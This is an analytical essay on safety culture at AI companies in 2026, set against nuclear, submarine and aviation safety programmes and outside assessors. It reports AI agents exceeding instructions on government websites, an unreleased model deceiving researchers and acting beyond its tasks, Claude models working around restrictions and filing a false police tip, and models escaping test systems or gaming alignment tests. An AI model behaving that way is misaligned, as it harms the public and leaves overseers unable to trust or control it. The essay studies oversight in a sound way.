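On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. It had just disclosed that, over the summer, its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions on several US government websites. In one case, an agent gathered freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have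 additional safeguards" and expected to pause again.

Days later OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, Gangwar reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

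This is the best piece of evidence in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI found the problem in internal tests before the public did, and its managers, unlike Boeing's with the 737 MAX, gave up a product they had expected to be a major improvement.

A single cancellation supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose a careful company would cancel 60 per cent of models that tested this badly, and a careless one would cancel 20 per cent, perhaps from fear of embarrassment. Someone who initially thought OpenAI was equally likely to be careful or careless should now think it 75 per cent likely to be careful. If OpenAI had also released three other models with equally bad results, that figure would fall to about 27 per cent. OpenAI has published safety reports on the models it released, but outsiders cannot easily tell how many internal warnings came before each launch or how managers dealt with them.

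OpenAI was also releasing models very quickly at the time. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation. A company that cancels one model and releases three others within a month is not reckless, but it is moving fast enough that Robinson could still reasonably call it a sprint.

A company's decision not to pause is even harder to interpret. In August, while OpenAI was holding back its training, Anthropic judged that its most capable models did not require a pause if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had a reason to look responsible and a reason to keep moving. Carrying on was sensible if Anthropic's safeguards were good enough and dangerous if they were not, and outsiders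 cannot tell which from the decision alone.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said its investigation found that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work requires.

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

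Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can raise a legitimate concern and break a confidentiality rule while doing so. Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret. But he wanted to know what kind of information was involved, which the company had not explained, before deciding whether such a drastic step was justified.

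In a just culture, the first test would be Johnston's substitution test, which is whether other researchers with the same duties would have shared the same information with METR in the same way. If so, the fault probably lies in unclear rules. It would also help to know whether OpenAI punishes employees equally severely when they mishandle information for reasons unrelated to safety, but neither answer is public.

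Other employees who see three colleagues lose their jobs after talking to an outside evaluator may decide to say less to the next one, even if the company had a good reason for the dismissals. The NRC expects plant managers to treat such a chilling effect as a problem in its own right. OpenAI has since let METR and three other outside groups assess its work from inside the company, which may reassure some employees, though people will still remember the dismissals.

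### Anthropic reports on its own models

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

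The suspension is stronger evidence of a safety culture than the report. Testing a model without the internet is less realistic, but Anthropic accepted that loss to remove a hazard whose effects had so far been small. The carrier crews did something similar when they investigated minor slips at once. Anthropic also chose to publish the report, which gave critics material they would otherwise have lacked.

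In one of the incidents, in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, so it probably wasted little of their time. But Anthropic took two months to find and report it, and the police called the delay unacceptable. In that time, a company that runs many evaluations could repeat the same mistake thousands of times before noticing it.

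The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor basis for ranking AI companies because, as with near misses at a nuclear plant, a higher count may mean more incidents or better detection. When OpenAI disclosed the incidents on government websites, it had already published six other reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour and introduced a procedure for tracking and disclosing such cases. A company that has reported no incidents may not have looked for them. Comparing how long each company takes to find an incident would be fairer, and companies would find it harder to improve their results by withholding reports.

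### The November statement against Anthropic

Anthropic has presented itself as the cautious AI company, and critics now judge it by that claim. On 18 November 2026 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They also cited its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous.

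The number of signatures shows how widely people share this opinion, but it is not evidence about Anthropic's daily work, since most of the signers have presumably never worked there. The two complaints are mainly about strategy, and a company could follow a dangerous strategy even if its staff report every error and listen to each other carefully.

Anthropic's decision to drop the pause commitment matters for culture because it removed a rule that could have settled a future argument about pausing. OpenAI's pause in August followed a rule of this kind. Without one, an Anthropic employee who wanted to stop a training run would have to persuade managers at the time, probably while a competitor was catching up.

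The usual defence of such a decision is that a pause by one company does little good if the others carry on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman has backed the idea. But Altman said in August that OpenAI would act on its own until the industry agreed on shared standards. The defence is weak if the danger comes from the company's own tests, as it did for Hugging Face, because a pause then removes a hazard whatever competitors do.

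### Scoring what companies promise

Several organisations grade AI companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts marks companies on subjects such as risk assessment and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received the highest overall grade, a C+. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores the frameworks in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks. In 2025 no company scored above 35 per cent.

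SaferAI's criteria include risk culture. Its assessors look for evidence that leaders set a good example and employees can speak up. They rely on what companies publish, so they can tell whether a company has a policy on raising concerns, but not whether an engineer would feel safe using it just before a launch. In Schein's terms, the score measures espoused values. NASA, which claimed that any employee could stop work, would probably have scored well before the Columbia accident.

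Scores of this kind also reward companies for writing well about their culture. A company can gain marks by adding a paragraph about its risk culture, but it gains none for having staff who constantly question each other if it never writes about that. Culture may also count for little in the total. If it makes up a tenth of the marks for governance, and governance makes up a quarter of the total, a company that gets no marks for culture loses only 2.5 points out of 100.

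The Future of Life Institute also sends companies a questionnaire, which can reveal unpublished facts. But the answers come from the companies themselves, usually from people whose job includes protecting the company's reputation.

Scoring documents is also useful because employees can cite a written promise in an argument and outsiders can check whether the company kept it. Fortune's reporters could compare the August pause with the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI had published the rule beforehand. Critics noticed that Anthropic had dropped its commitment because the commitment had been in writing. A high score is only a reason to examine what people do, but a low score deserves attention because a company that has promised nothing is hard to hold to account.

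### A poll of AI workers

In October 2026 a public relations firm, Movchan Agency, announced that 82 per cent of AI workers had kept a concern to themselves in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and that more than half had done so more than once. Mousicos reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (2026) that 42 per cent gave fear of being blacklisted in the industry as a reason, and 40 per cent gave fear of losing shares.

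If this were true of the leading AI companies, it would be worse than anything the NRC has found among its own staff. But the figure means little unless the people who answered resemble AI workers in general. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 AI workers have kept quiet about a concern. If 20 per cent of those 3,000 answer a poll on the subject, but only 2 per cent of the other 7,000 do, 600 of the 740 answers will come from people who kept quiet. The poll result will then be that 81 per cent of AI workers stay silent, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

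A larger poll would not help, because 100,000 workers with the same pattern of answers would still produce the wrong figure of 81 per cent, only with a smaller margin of error. The NRC's consultants avoided much of this problem by inviting every permanent employee and getting answers from most of them.

The question was also broad. It covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration counted the same as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous model. "AI worker" could mean a researcher at OpenAI or someone who adds a chatbot to a shop's website. And a public relations firm benefits from a striking headline.

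The poll suggests that a more careful survey should ask whether employees' shares affect their attitudes to delaying a launch. Many employees of AI companies own shares that could be worth far more than their salaries, and a delay could reduce that value. Nuclear plant workers rarely stand to lose so much money from a delay. A standard questionnaire from another industry would probably not cover this financial interest.

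### Europe's code of practice and the missing surveys

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives AI companies a reason to ask their staff about safety culture. The Code explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to promote a "healthy risk culture" among the people who manage the most serious risks.

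The code gives examples of what would indicate such a culture. Leaders would explain the company's safety framework to staff, and employees could challenge decisions about risk. Pay and promotion would not encourage excessive risk-taking. Staff would use the internal channels for reporting concerns, and managers would act on the reports. In anonymous surveys, employees would say that they feel comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework.

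Like the NRC's approach, this combines employees' answers with records of what they do, so it comes much closer to measuring culture than scoring documents does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could start to enforce those on general-purpose models in August 2026.

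The measure still has gaps. The code gives surveys only as an example, so a company can sign it and rely on other indicators. It does not prescribe a questionnaire or a minimum response rate, or require companies to publish the results. A company could ask its staff one favourably worded question, get 90 per cent agreement and report a healthy risk culture. Some companies may already have good surveys that only they and the regulator have seen.

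Outsiders cannot answer some basic questions about a company's safety culture until it publishes a staff survey. At OpenAI, for example, surveys from before and after the dismissals could show whether safety researchers had become more reluctant to speak to outside evaluators. The company says the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out, but the three researchers fear that the dismissals silenced others. Anonymous answers from current staff would be better evidence than either side's word.

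## Could AI companies acquire a safety culture as other industries did?

AI companies could copy many of the methods that made nuclear plants, submarines and airliners safer, but the pressures that kept those methods in use would be harder to reproduce. American nuclear operators inspected each other because an accident at one plant could ruin them all, and because a regulator could shut a plant that ignored its peers. An AI company may gain customers from a competitor's accident, and no American regulator licenses AI models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside the companies, but largely on terms that the companies could change.

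### Nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a stuck valve let cooling water escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and operators who misread the situation made it worse. About half the core melted. The accident probably killed nobody, but it destroyed a nearly new reactor and threatened the whole industry. Within a year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant.

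About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant to watch people work, and then grades the plant. The team includes staff from other plants, who know where a colleague might hide a problem. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees described how INPO showed the grades to the utilities' chief executives at an annual meeting, where an executive with a bad grade had to sit among peers who had seen it. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

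Utilities had a financial reason to worry about safety at each other's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. The maximum is now more than $100 million for each reactor, so an owner of four could pay over $400 million for an accident at another company's plant.

Peer pressure was sometimes not enough on its own. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility's board a letter severely criticising the utility's management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

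Unplanned shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from several a year around 1980 to about one by 2010. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations probably contributed to the decline, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had a financial incentive to prevent shutdowns because a reactor earns nothing while it is offline.

### Submarine builders have to prove their work

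The submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 joints of this type, and 14 per cent of those were below standard. If the untested joints had the same defect rate, about 400 of them were also below standard when Thresher went to sea.

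The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a certification programme that covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and those that help a flooding submarine return to the surface. For each part, builders must produce recorded evidence, such as a test result, that the material and the work meet the specification. The manager responsible for the schedule cannot waive a requirement alone, because separate engineering and safety authorities must agree.

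The Navy counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 20 more by now, but it has lost only one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. SUBSAFE is not the only reason, because submarines improved in other ways too, but few safety programmes have a record this good.

Kroll and colleagues count Scorpion, the exception, as covered by SUBSAFE and report that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service faster. The Navy, however, has told Congress that Scorpion was never certified. The cause of the loss is still disputed, but in both accounts the submarine sailed without work that SUBSAFE was meant to guarantee.

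### Pilots learn to report and to object

Aviation's confidential reporting system grew out of a warning that reached only one airline's pilots. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA began collecting reports for the whole industry in 1976, with the limited protection from punishment that Reason described.

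Another accident led airlines to change how crews talk to each other. In December 1978 a United captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing-gear problem. His crew knew fuel was running low but did not warn him forcefully enough. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

In 1981 United Airlines introduced what is now called crew resource management training, and regulators later made such training compulsory for airlines. Junior officers practise stating a concern plainly and repeating it if the captain does not respond, while captains practise asking for objections. Crews rehearse this together in a simulator so that challenging a captain becomes a normal part of the job.

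Studies have found that the training improves how crews work together, but crashes are too rare for researchers to measure how many it has prevented. An airline that penalises captains for delays would undermine the training.

### Davis-Besse and the limits of inspection

By 2002 the Davis-Besse plant had everything the nuclear industry had built for safety since Three Mile Island, including INPO visits and on-site NRC inspectors. Its managers still put off the inspections that would have revealed the corroded reactor vessel, because they wanted to save money and stay on schedule.

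The regulator also gave way to schedule pressure. In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the cost to the owner strongly influenced this decision. In 2006 the owner agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

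INPO concludes that problems develop when a plant's safety environment gets too little attention. It published its first principles of nuclear safety culture in 2004, 25 years after the Three Mile Island accident. The system worked in part, since workers found the damage during the shutdown the NRC had demanded. But years of good results had made both the owner and its inspectors less suspicious, much as successful flights did at NASA.

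### Do AI companies face the same pressures?

The nuclear industry had several advantages when it reformed, and aviation and the Navy shared most of them:

- a disaster or near-disaster that everyone in the industry had seen
- broad agreement about the main hazards
- a reason for each organisation to care about safety at the others
- an authority that could punish those who ignored their peers

The Navy needed no peer pressure because it owned all the submarines and could refuse to let one dive.

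The management researcher Akhil Bhardwaj thinks AI companies could follow the nuclear industry's example. His October 2026 article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, describes these companies as hostages of one another, the phrase Rees had used for nuclear utilities. He considers government regulation essential, but asks whether companies can act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences.

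AI companies have had visible failures, though no disaster on the scale of Thresher. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Bhardwaj mentions an AI system that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. He warns that a later incident could shut down an electricity grid or cause mass misdiagnosis. An industry can change without many deaths, as nuclear power did after Three Mile Island, and the incidents of 2026 led to paused training and new outside assessors. But the alarm may not last, given Microsoft's relapse after its reforms of 2002.

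People agree much less about the hazards of AI than Navy engineers did about the hazard of seawater. The engineers could argue about how to keep it out, but they all accepted that they had to. Many people in AI companies worry most about losing control of future systems, while Kroll and colleagues reject that concern as a distraction from harm that AI causes within real organisations today.

The comparison between AI companies and utilities is weakest on shared liability. A utility had reason to stop a careless competitor, because an accident would cost them both money. AI companies are also affected by their competitors' conduct, but Bhardwaj fears that they will copy a careless competitor to avoid falling behind.

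Utilities also rarely competed for the same customers, so they could show each other how they worked, whereas AI companies guard their methods closely. INPO regards safety, production and cost control at a nuclear plant as complementary, since a well-run reactor is both safer and more profitable. An AI company that tests a model for three more months may make it safer, but earns nothing from it in that time.

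Lawmakers could make AI companies share liability for each other's accidents, as Congress did with reactor owners in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. If five AI companies had to split the cost of any disaster equally, up to $10 billion, each could lose up to $2 billion because of a competitor's carelessness. They would have a reason to demand inspections of each other, although they would still need to agree on what inspectors should look for.

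The authority backing peer oversight is also weak in the United States. On 29 September 2026 leading technology companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, independent external auditing and board supervision. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Steinbock (2026) objects in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that it has no effective means of enforcement. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

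The Peach Bottom case supports these critics' argument. INPO could inspect and embarrass a utility, but senior managers left only after the NRC had closed the plant. Companies that sell general-purpose AI in Europe face more pressure than the American accord provides, because European regulators have binding rules.

### Do nuclear methods need nuclear physics?

Nuclear engineers understand how reactors fail much better than AI researchers understand how models fail, which weakens Robinson's comparison. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks much of the talk of auditing and verifying AI companies is premature, because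 the companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could check.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reaches a similar conclusion. Changing the wording of a test can significantly change how a model performs, and nobody can anticipate every situation in which the model might do harm. The review cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A certificate like SUBSAFE's for a model's behaviour would therefore give little assurance that the model is safe.

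This is a serious objection to copying the nuclear industry's calculations, but much of what these industries learned does not depend on physics. A flight engineer can warn that fuel is low without any theory. An AI company could likewise share reports of near misses with competitors, let a junior researcher halt a test, and require managers to show that it is safe to continue. Kroll and colleagues point out that surprising behaviour in complex, poorly understood software is much older than modern AI. They argue that people neglect established engineering methods because they believe machine learning is entirely new.

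AI companies could also copy SUBSAFE's narrow scope. Under the programme, the Navy certifies only that water should stay out of a submarine and that the crew can recover if it gets in. An AI company could similarly require recorded evidence about the barriers around a model before each risky test. Engineers would check that the test system has no route to the internet, that the monitoring works, and that an alarm stops the model automatically. The two OpenAI failures in 2026 that Robinson cited involved equipment of this kind, which engineers understand far better than the model itself.

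Such a certificate would still provide less assurance than the Navy's. Engineers can calculate the pressure that seawater exerts, but a capable model can search for weaknesses in its test system and try thousands of routes out, including some that the certifiers never considered.

### Why companies cannot install a culture

Some obstacles to a safety culture come from the way AI companies work. AI developers are seldom the first people their mistakes would hurt, whereas pilots can die in crashes they cause and submarine crews depend on every joint in the hull. The worst harms from AI may also be years away. People in other industries build safe habits by repeating checklists and drills for familiar hazards, but AI researchers have few established drills for a model that hides what it can do.

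AI companies also inherited habits from universities, where researchers share results openly and few have to consider whether their work is dangerous, and from start-ups, which prize speed. They have mostly hired people for technical talent. A new safety department will find such habits hard to change once a large group shares them, and people who do not care about safety may treat its audits as a formality.

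The lack of routine is probably the easiest of these problems to solve, because AI companies test and train models all the time. Before every large training run, a team could rehearse stopping a model and time how long it takes. The two and a half hours OpenAI took to act on an alarm show why such a drill would be valuable.

High reliability is also a skill, and people can have good intentions without it. The staff of a small website may be honest and deeply worried about AI, and still reasonably accept that they will sometimes break the front page. They would have to change how they work before they could safely develop dangerous AI. Leaders and the most respected researchers need to want that change, because others copy what they do under pressure. If speed comes first and safety second, people will tend to spend only the leftover time on safety, and there may be none.

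The rules also have to make sense to the people who follow them. Workers in biological laboratories complain that some precautions exist mainly to protect managers from blame, and people who learn to ignore a pointless rule may ignore an important one too. Adding rules just to delay AI development is a poor way to build habits inside a company, though it could work as outside regulation and might appeal to people who want a slowdown.

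Kroll and colleagues, following Silbey, warn against the more basic mistake of treating culture as an operating system that an organisation can install.

The nuclear industry's history is consistent with this warning. For its first 25 years, INPO mostly inspected plants and put pressure on the executives responsible for bad ones, rather than starting by distributing a list of traits. Managers can therefore influence a culture by changing who has power and what gets rewarded, even if they cannot predict exactly how people will respond.

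Kroll and colleagues apply the same reasoning to official critics. Experiments have found that a team member playing devil's advocate has limited effect when the others know the dissent is only a procedure. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Otherwise the organisation may appear to examine itself without changing anything.

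### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether a company kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September to do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

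Evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model. This is a good reason to put assessors inside the company, where they can see how people work.

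Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. OpenAI followed in November with pilots involving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

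The table compares these arrangements with the inspectors whom the NRC stations at nuclear plants.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots | NRC resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI | The regulator |
| Time inside | 11 weeks for the first published assessment | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research | Usually several years at one site |
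| Access | Similar to an employee's, with limits | Limited to an agreed scope | Equal to a plant employee's, by law |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require redactions | Assessors publish, and OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | The NRC publishes regular inspection reports |
| Power to stop work | None announced | None announced | The NRC can order a shutdown |

METR's first major assessment, which examined how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, shows both the value and the limits of this access. METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held roughly 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the staff also studied internal performance data and employee surveys, but did not have unrestricted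 access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers know they are relying on METR's judgement, but they cannot check it.

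In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set. This disagreement is better evidence of METR's independence than any promise not to veto a report, because Anthropic had a reason to prefer a different answer.

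Critics doubt that METR could act as a check in a more serious dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to give up the audit. METR says it received free use of Anthropic's models for the assessment but no payment, which removes one conflict of interest but leaves the social ties. The NRC has the same worry about its own inspectors, so it moves them to another plant after at most seven years.

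OpenAI's pilots are narrower. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Six people from Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert their own training or control. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed that it fell short, but welcomed it because the assessors were credible and OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily.

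Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is a useful safeguard because, if OpenAI refuses to show it an important record, Apollo could tell readers that its conclusions have a gap. A short visit with this right may be worth more than a long one whose favourable report omits what the assessors missed.

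These assessments concentrate on models, tests and safeguards, so they may reveal little about whether employees feel free to stop a launch. OpenAI's rules for the pilots do cover discussions with employees. This matters because OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved contact with METR. Assessors could ask researchers in confidence whether they now hesitate to speak to outsiders, and publish the answers without naming anyone.

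A company can also end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each withdraw at any point from the exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A nuclear operator cannot remove its resident inspectors, although Davis-Besse showed that even permanent access does not guarantee that inspectors will notice a problem.

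Inspections can be useful even when their results are confidential. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, does not publish its plant evaluations, which probably helps staff to speak frankly. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the same plants, publishes its own findings and can order repairs. AI companies could similarly keep assessors' reports confidential to protect trade secrets, if a government body received the full reports and had the power to act on them.
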